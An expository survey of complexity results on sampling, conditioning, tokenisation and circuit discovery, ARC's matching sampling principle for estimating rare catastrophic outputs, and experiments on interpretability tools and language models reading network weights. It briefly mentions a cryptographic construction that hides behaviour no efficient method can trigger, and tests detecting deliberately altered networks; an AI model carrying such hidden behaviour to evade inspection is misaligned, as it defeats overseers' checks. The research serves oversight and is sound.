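Training a new model to write only acceptable texts can't solve the problem in general either. Kim and colleagues prove that, if P differs from NP, there are a polynomial-time autoregressive model and a polynomial-time test such that no polynomial-time autoregressive model has the original model's distribution conditioned on passing the test. The original model writes a random instance of an NP-hard problem followed by a proposed solution, and the test checks the solution. An autoregressive model of the accepted texts would have to give an instance non-zero probability exactly when a solution exists. We could compute that probability by multiplying the model's probabilities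 for each successive token of the instance, and so solve the NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

The theorem rules out an exact match but allows approximations. Kim and colleagues propose training a model to approximate the conditioned distribution, then applying rejection sampling to that model. Every output satisfies the condition and fewer attempts are needed, but the distribution is no longer exactly right.

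Pachet and Roy call the distortions in such methods hidden biases. Their #P-hardness result applies to methods that compute the exact probability of meeting the condition after each possible next token. It doesn't show that sampling under a condition is as hard as exact counting. If NP = RP, Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani's algorithm would sample satisfying inputs almost uniformly without counting them exactly.

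### What an autoregressive model cannot represent

Kim and colleagues' result builds on a 2021 paper by Lin and colleagues that compares autoregressive models with energy-based ones. An energy-based model, such as an MRF with all its nodes visible, assigns each string an unnormalised weight that is easy to compute. Lin and colleagues use a distribution in which a string of length ℓ has weight $(1/3)^{\ell+1}$ if it consists of a formula followed by an input that satisfies it, and 0 otherwise. Computing a weight therefore only requires checking one input.

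Writing such strings from left to right is much harder. Once the formula is complete, the next symbol can be 1 only if some satisfying input begins with 1, and deciding this is NP-hard. Lin and colleagues prove that no efficient autoregressive model gives non-zero probability to exactly these strings. This holds even with unlimited training time and different parameters for each text length, provided the number of parameters grows at most polynomially with the length. The proof assumes that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve NP-complete problems, even with a separately designed circuit for each input length, which is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

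This limit comes with the easy answers in the first table. The weights of an MRF can represent distributions that no efficient method can sample, while an efficient autoregressive model can represent only distributions that it can also sample and score. A model could avoid this limit by storing the answers for all formulas up to some length, but the storage needed would grow exponentially with that length.

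The order in which a language model writes text can determine whether it can sample a distribution efficiently. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) consider sentences of the form "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", where the factors are large random primes. A program can easily produce these sentences by choosing the primes and multiplying them before it writes anything. An autoregressive model has to write m before the factors, so it must be able to factor m. If factoring is hard on average, the output distribution of any efficient left-to-right model is at a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the true distribution once the numbers are long enough. If the sentences read "p₁ × p₂ = m" instead, the model would only have to multiply.

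This example comes from an appendix and is consistent with the paper's main theorem. The theorem states that minimising next-token prediction error can produce a recurrent neural network whose next k tokens no test network of limited size can reliably distinguish from real text. Checking a sentence by multiplying two primes is an easy test, but the trained network could pass it because the theorem lets its running time grow exponentially with k, which would leave enough time to factor the numbers by brute force.

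### Hidden symbols

Hiding some of the symbols of an autoregressive model makes even the probability of one complete visible output hard to compute. Lin and colleagues discuss models that generate hidden symbols before the visible ones, such as language models that generate an analysis before continuing the visible text. The probability of a visible answer is then a sum over all the analyses that could precede it.

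A model could, for instance, generate a random input in hidden symbols and then a visible formula, adding only clauses that the input satisfies. Every formula it generates therefore has a solution. Sampling from this model is easy, but deciding whether it could produce a given formula is as hard as satisfiability. Comparing two models with hidden symbols is also harder than comparing fully visible ones. Any sampling circuit can be written as a model whose hidden symbols are the circuit's random bits and whose visible symbols are its output, so the comparison includes the problem Statistical Difference from the section on running a model.

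In a language model, the boundaries between tokens are also hidden from someone who sees only the text. The same text can come from different token sequences, called its tokenisations. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word "Tokens" has 52 tokenisations in the vocabulary of Meta's language model Llama 2, and that the paper's abstract has more than $10^{267}$. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenisations.

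Geh and colleagues prove that this sum is #P-hard to compute and that deciding whether any tokenisation exceeds a given probability is NP-complete. They encode each variable of a formula as the letters "abc", which can be tokenised as a + bc for true or ab + c for false. They then add one d for each clause, and the model gives that d a high probability only if the earlier splits satisfy the clause. For (x₁ OR x₂) AND x₃, the text is "abcabcabcdd", and the three most probable of its eight tokenisations correspond to the three satisfying inputs. In the trained models they tested, the standard tokenisation usually carried almost all of the probability, so including the others rarely made much difference.

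### Finding the neurons behind a behaviour

Interpretability researchers also ask which parts of a network produce a given behaviour. They often look for a circuit, meaning a small set of neurons responsible for the behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this search in multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer of neurons computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Computing the output for a given input is easy and involves no probabilities. The search is difficult because of the number of possible sets of neurons.

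Two of their problems start from a network M, an input x and a size limit u:

- **Sufficient circuit:** find at most u neurons that produce the output M(x) by themselves, with all other neurons removed.
- **Circuit ablation:** find at most u neurons whose removal from the network changes the output M(x).

The answers can differ even in a tiny network. Suppose three hidden neurons h₁, h₂ and h₃ are active on input x, and the output neuron fires if 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃ is at least 2. h₁ alone is enough to make the output neuron fire, but removing only h₁ doesn't change the output, because h₂ and h₃ together also reach 2. The smallest set of hidden neurons whose removal changes the output is h₁ and either h₂ or h₃.

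Adolfi and colleagues prove that both problems are NP-complete. The same holds for a version of activation patching, a common technique in which researchers replace the activity of some neurons with their activity on another input and observe whether the output changes. Counting the sufficient circuits of a given network is #P-complete. Under a standard assumption about restricted problems, the difficulty remains even when the network is shallow or the circuit is small. No efficient algorithm can always find a sufficient circuit that is within a fixed number of neurons, or a fixed percentage, of the smallest one's size.

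These results concern a single input. If the circuit has to agree with the network on every possible input, the problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and is probably harder than any problem in NP. We can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on all inputs can be infeasible, because a circuit that agrees with the network on a large test set may still differ from it elsewhere. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why circuits found on test data sometimes fail on other data.

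Multilayer perceptrons are part of transformers, the networks used in most language models, so Adolfi and colleagues argue that their results are also relevant to the search for circuits in language models.

Some useful problems remain tractable, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit together with one neuron in it whose removal changes the output. We can find one by removing neurons in any order until the output changes. The circuit consists of the neurons present just before the change, and the last neuron removed is necessary. In the example above, removing h₂ leaves the output unchanged, and then removing h₁ changes it. This gives the circuit {h₁, h₃}, in which h₁ is necessary but h₃ is not. For 1,000 neurons in a fixed order, a binary search takes about ten runs of the network to find a point where the output changes, provided that removing all the neurons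 changes it.

A widely used automated method by Conmy and colleagues also removes components one at a time and keeps those whose removal has a large effect. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but that a method this fast is unlikely to find minimal ones in general. Quasi-minimal versions of activation patching are also tractable.

Finding neurons that respond to a concept is also easy, if "respond" means being active above a threshold on every example in one list and below it on every example in another. We only need to run the network on each example and record every neuron's activity. Testing whether a behaviour survives the removal of each subset of a group of neurons is feasible if the group is small. For 20 neurons and one input, it takes about a million runs.

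## Are trained networks as hard to read as the worst case?

The hard models in the proofs above all have weights computed from a chosen circuit, matrix or graph. Training instead starts from random weights and makes many small changes, each of which tends to improve the network's predictions on a set of examples. The resulting network may have regularities that make it much easier to predict than a model that encodes an arbitrary circuit. Long and Servedio made a similar suggestion about restricted Boltzmann machines, whose parameters seem to stay smaller in practice than their proof requires.

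The main reply comes from cryptography. Under standard assumptions, almost every model in some families is hard to predict, such as those built from a one-way permutation. These models can be built in polynomial time, so an efficient process can produce an unreadable network. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) also cites a cryptographic construction that gives a network hidden behaviour that no polynomial-time method can trigger.

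People designed these examples too, so they don't show that ordinary training produces such networks. But nobody has proved that it doesn't. A proof would need a precise description of the networks that training typically produces, and those depend on the data as well as the algorithm.

A language model's prompt can also contain the hard counting problem, as in the earlier example of a logical formula, and orderly weights do not make that problem any easier. Training could therefore make a model predictable on most prompts but not all.

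### The matching sampling principle

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, turns the hope that networks have usable structure into a conjecture. Running a network on sampled inputs gives rough estimates of its behaviour, and the conjecture is that an algorithm that reasons from the weights can do at least as well.

The Center wants to estimate how often a network produces a catastrophic output. Its later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a plan to train a model until this estimate is acceptably small.

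Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one random input in a million, independently of the others. The probability of a catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, so finding one by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can instead use about $3 \times 10^6$ runs, a million to estimate each condition's probability, and multiply the results. The estimate is rough, because each condition appears only about once in its million runs.

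The shortcut depends on the three conditions being independent. If all three held at once for one input in $10^{12}$, the estimate would be a million times too low, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the error, so the evidence for independence has to come from the structure of the network.

To state the principle, let $M_\theta$ be a network with parameters θ that turns a string of random bits x into a number, such as 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. An estimator G receives θ, an explanation π of how the network works, and a tolerance ε. In the Alignment Research Center's first version, every architecture M has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

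- G takes no longer than a constant multiple of $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
- The squared error of G's estimate is at most $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$.
- G is "mechanistic".

The limits on time and error match those of sampling, because the average of $1/\varepsilon^2$ independent runs has exactly this expected squared error. With ε = 0.01, the estimator has about as much time as 10,000 runs take. If the network outputs 0 and 1 equally often, the estimate must be within 0.005 of the true average.

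The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average from the network's structure rather than generalising from examples. Suppose it runs a network with n input bits on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, while its explanation of the network suggests an average of 0 and gives no reason for the 1s. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should give $100/2^n$, because it does not generalise from those 100 inputs to the others. If the network does output 1 on every input, the Center expects a short explanation to exist, but the estimator can give 1 only if it has that explanation.

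An explanation can improve an estimate of how often a circuit outputs 1. For example, the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃) outputs 1 on 1/8 of its inputs, but treating the two brackets as independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The explanation that x₂ appears in both brackets is enough to correct the estimate without running the circuit.

Some averages are partly accidental, and no explanation can account for them. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first ten matter, and it happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 settings. An explanation that identifies these ten bits lets the estimator run the circuit on all 1,024 settings. If there is time for only 512, the estimator can assume that half of the others give 1. Its standard error is then about 0.011, compared with 0.022 for 512 random samples, so understanding the structure helps only modestly.

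For this reason, the goal under the principle is only to match sampling. The Center considers trained networks highly structured, and it expects that a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured ones, though the principle does not imply this.

### Preventing the explanation from stating the answer

The first version has a flaw: the explanation could simply state the network's average output, and G could copy it. To prevent this, the Center divides the input into a context c and a random part x. The estimator must find the average over x for a randomly chosen c, using an explanation that does not depend on c. A long context has far too many possible values for an explanation of roughly the network's size to list an answer for each. The error must now satisfy

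$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr].$$

In a language model, c could be the prompt and x the random choices the model uses to write its answer. The condition covers the average context because some contexts are too hard. For example, a context can contain an arbitrary program for the network to run, and an explanation of the network would not explain that program.

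This version still requires only that an explanation exist, which is little help to someone who can't find it. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes a "train and explain" version. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into parameters T(s), where s determines the initial weights and the choice of training examples. For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s) and takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The error bound then applies to the average over both seeds and contexts.

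The explaining algorithm can follow every step of training and build its explanation along the way. If it takes as long as the training, the total time doubles, which the Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. An outside inspector who receives only the finished weights would not have this advantage.

The estimator also has to accept the explanation without verifying it. For example, a training algorithm might try many random networks and keep one whose average is unusual by chance. The explaining algorithm would have this information but might have no short way to prove it. If the estimator had to verify explanations, the Center would multiply its allowed time by the explanation's maximum length, which is about the number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the estimator could take about a billion times as long, which the Center doubts is feasible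 in practice.

### Why this is compatible with the hardness results

An estimator can match sampling without solving the problems that sampling can't solve. The earlier model writes 40 random bits and then the value of a formula with at most one solution. For this model, an estimator that always answers 0 satisfies the error bound for any budget up to about $2^{40}$ runs. If the formula has one solution, the true average is $p = 2^{-40}$, the squared error is $p^2$, and the bound allows about $\varepsilon^2 p$. With a larger budget, the estimator has time to try every input.

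Predicting the bit x₁ of a hard Markov random field means estimating the probability that x₁ = 1 given that the input satisfies a circuit. This probability is a ratio of two averages, the share of all inputs that satisfy the circuit and have x₁ = 1 divided by the share that satisfy the circuit. If both shares are around $2^{-100}$, an estimator can match the accuracy of sampling by answering 0 for each, but the ratio can't be estimated from those answers.

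The principle's main form also allows explanations that nobody can find efficiently. In this respect they resemble the short proofs that define NP, such as a satisfying input. In the train-and-explain version, an algorithm must find the explanation efficiently, but it is given the random choices that produced the weights. If those choices included a satisfying input, the algorithm could copy it into the explanation.

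### Cases with known algorithms

By the end of 2025, the Alignment Research Center had reported an algorithm for one geometric problem and some variations of it. The problem is to find what share of all directions in n-dimensional space are within 90 degrees of every one of k randomly chosen directions. For two perpendicular directions in a plane, the share is a quarter, but there is no such simple picture for many directions in a high-dimensional space. The answer also gives the probability that a layer of neurons with random weights outputs only zeros, if each neuron outputs 0 whenever its weighted sum is negative.

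The algorithm approximates the set of allowed directions by a polynomial, which it updates as it adds each of the k directions. It uses the highest degree that the time limit permits, then calculates the polynomial's average exactly. The Center reports that this competes with sampling in theory and in practice. The same approach estimates the share of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. Exact counting is #P-hard for arbitrary formulas, but here the formulas are random and the estimate only has to be as accurate as sampling.

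The Center also believes it has an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The algorithm uses the means, variances and covariances of one layer's neurons, and similar measures for larger groups of neurons, to estimate those of the next layer. In tests it was competitive with sampling. The proof, which was still a sketch in 2025, covers very wide networks with a fixed number of layers.

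Only one of the Center's cases involves training. The network has one very wide hidden layer, and training changes only the weights between that layer and the output. The explanation contains coefficients that describe the network's function, and the Center thinks an explaining algorithm could learn them during training. Finding the average then requires summing an infinite series, which the Center can do efficiently only in some cases. It has no solution for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, even if the weights are random. The algorithms the Center considers complete therefore cover random problems, not the trained networks that the objection to the hardness results is about.

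Simple sampling is also easy to beat when estimating the probability of rare events. Importance sampling draws the relevant inputs more often and corrects for this afterwards, which can be much faster if someone knows which inputs are likely to produce the event. The talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that use a network's internals beat simple sampling at estimating small probabilities, and calls the matching sampling principle a conjecture. The Center's executive director describes its research agenda as "an ambitious bet" in *returning to arc*.

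### Predicting decisions from ten examples

Experiments can test whether current tools gain anything from a network's internals. For a benchmark called Pando, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the input's ten labelled fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower.

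One third of the models also learned to state the true reasons for their decisions, and another third learned to give false reasons based on irrelevant fields. The rest had no training in explanation. A second language model saw ten inputs with the resulting decisions, sometimes along with the output of one interpretability tool on the same inputs. It wrote down a rule, and a third model used this rule to predict the decisions on 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, with a margin of error of about two points:

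| Information used | No trained explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Examples, with a vote among decision trees that fit them | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

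Gradients and relevance patching were the only tools that helped reliably. A gradient measures how strongly the decision would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and relevance patching refines this idea. When the model's explanations were absent or false, these tools raised accuracy by about three to five points over examples alone. Asking for the model's own explanations worked better than any tool when those explanations were true.

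Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient-based scores depended mainly on whether a field belonged to the rule. Scores from most other tools varied more with which field it was, regardless of its role in the decision. An AI agent then spent about 25 hours testing 78 ways to improve the predictions, but gained only one or two points over relevance patching and found no new source of information.

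Looking inside the network therefore added a little to what could be learned from ten runs of the model. Voting among decision trees, which did not use the internals, came within about three points of relevance patching in every group, although it had the advantage of being given the form of the rules. With three example runs, relevance patching led by about ten points when explanations were absent or false, and its lead shrank as the number of examples grew. An inspector who has the weights can usually run the model far more than ten times.

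### An audit with and without the weights

According to *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), Takehi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could read the weights of small networks and tell what the networks did. Critics objected that the report combined reading raw weights with writing and running code. Liu and Yang tested these abilities separately on networks with 105 to 38,401 weights.

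The networks were trained on simulated patients to predict death within a month of a brain haemorrhage. Most of the simulations contained one artificial relationship, such as a risk that rose when a laboratory value exceeded 6. Astra had to describe each network with a simple formula. The formula counted as correct if it gave the relationship the right direction and at least half its true strength.

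When Astra had the weights but no tools, it found the relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it found a threshold in all three attempts but an interaction between two laboratory values in only one. It reported that it could not carry out its planned calculation, and instead approximated the network around one typical patient.

With a tool for running calculations, Astra found the relationship in all 39 attempts, at every size tested, and reported no false ones in 21 attempts on networks without an added relationship. In 18 of these 60 attempts, Astra could run the network through the tool but could not see its weights, and the results were just as accurate.

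Another test used a 209-weight network trained on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65. With the calculation tool, Astra identified this group in all six attempts, three with the weights and three without. A simple search program that only ran the network found nearly the same group in under a second, with an age limit of 70 instead of 65. Liu and Yang had designed the program knowing what kind of group to look for.

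In these tests, access to the weights gave no measurable benefit beyond running the network and calculating with the results. But the tests favoured sampling. The networks had at most 20 inputs, and the group with understated deaths made up about 4% of patients, so ordinary runs could reveal it. They would be unlikely to reveal a behaviour that occurs once in $10^{18}$ inputs. Liu and Yang also describe a study by Nusrat and Nusrat in which reading the weights worked better than a limited number of runs without calculation tools.

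### Reading raw weights

In other experiments, Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 only the weights of image classifiers, as plain text. Each classifier had about 125,000 parameters, and Claude had no tools, so it could not run them. Some of its deductions were accurate. It worked out that the training of one network had stopped after about three steps. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, it saw that the outputs fell into two groups, which it recognised as vehicles and animals.

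Ahmed then changed the order of the ten outputs without changing what the network computed. Claude found the two groups in their new positions but named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order, so all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. It also mistook a 99.57% accurate classifier of satellite images for a classifier of animal photographs. Claude could read local patterns in the weights, but it seems to have guessed much of their meaning from familiar datasets. Most of the tests were single attempts, and none compared reading the weights with running the network.

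Kabra and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters specifically to read the weights of transformers with only about 2,000 parameters. In one experiment, the model had to calculate a transformer's output from its weights and an input. It failed to do this in one pass, but reached 99% accuracy on new networks when it performed each of five weight multiplications in turn and ordinary code applied the non-linear steps. This procedure reproduces a run of the small network but uses far more computation.

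In another experiment, the model answered questions about unusual features of the weights, and the researchers used its answers to compute a score meant to separate 50 normal networks from 50 they had deliberately altered. Its training included no networks of the altered kind. For a mixture of four types of alteration, an altered network scored higher than a normal one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

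A simple statistic of the weights scored higher than the trained model on one type of alteration (93% against 89%) but much lower on another (45% against 77%). In the test with the best results, catching 94% of altered networks meant wrongly flagging 20% of normal ones. Kabra and colleagues compared their model only with statistics of the weights, so their results don't show whether running the networks would have worked as well.

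### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Running a network on familiar inputs may not show what it will do on new ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using 270 transformers of one to three layers that classified strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Under one rule, a string is valid if it has equally many opening and closing brackets. A second rule also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The two rules gave the same answer on every training string, but they disagree on strings such as ")(", which has one bracket of each kind in the wrong order.

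All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so Li and colleagues could not tell from those answers which rule each network would apply to unfamiliar ones. They looked at the networks' attention, which controls how much each part of the input contributes at a given step. In some networks, the attention on familiar strings distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. These networks usually followed the nesting rule on new strings. No one-layer network had such a pattern, and none learned the nesting rule. In another 79 transformers that turned English statements into questions, a similar attention pattern predicted whether a network would use sentence structure or move the first auxiliary verb.

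The bracket patterns did not always help the networks apply the nesting rule. When Li and colleagues replaced all attention with equal attention to every earlier symbol, some networks got worse at applying the rule and others got better. A pattern can therefore predict what a network will do without causing it. The same change reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a test on those strings would have missed most of its effect.

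Here the internals gave information that runs on familiar inputs did not. But that information came from running the networks, not from the weights alone, and anyone who knows the two possible rules can find out directly which one a network follows by running it on a few strings like ")(". Attention patterns would be more useful if they could predict behaviour on inputs nobody has thought to test. Li and colleagues knew both rules in advance, and established the link between attention and behaviour by testing many networks on the unfamiliar strings.
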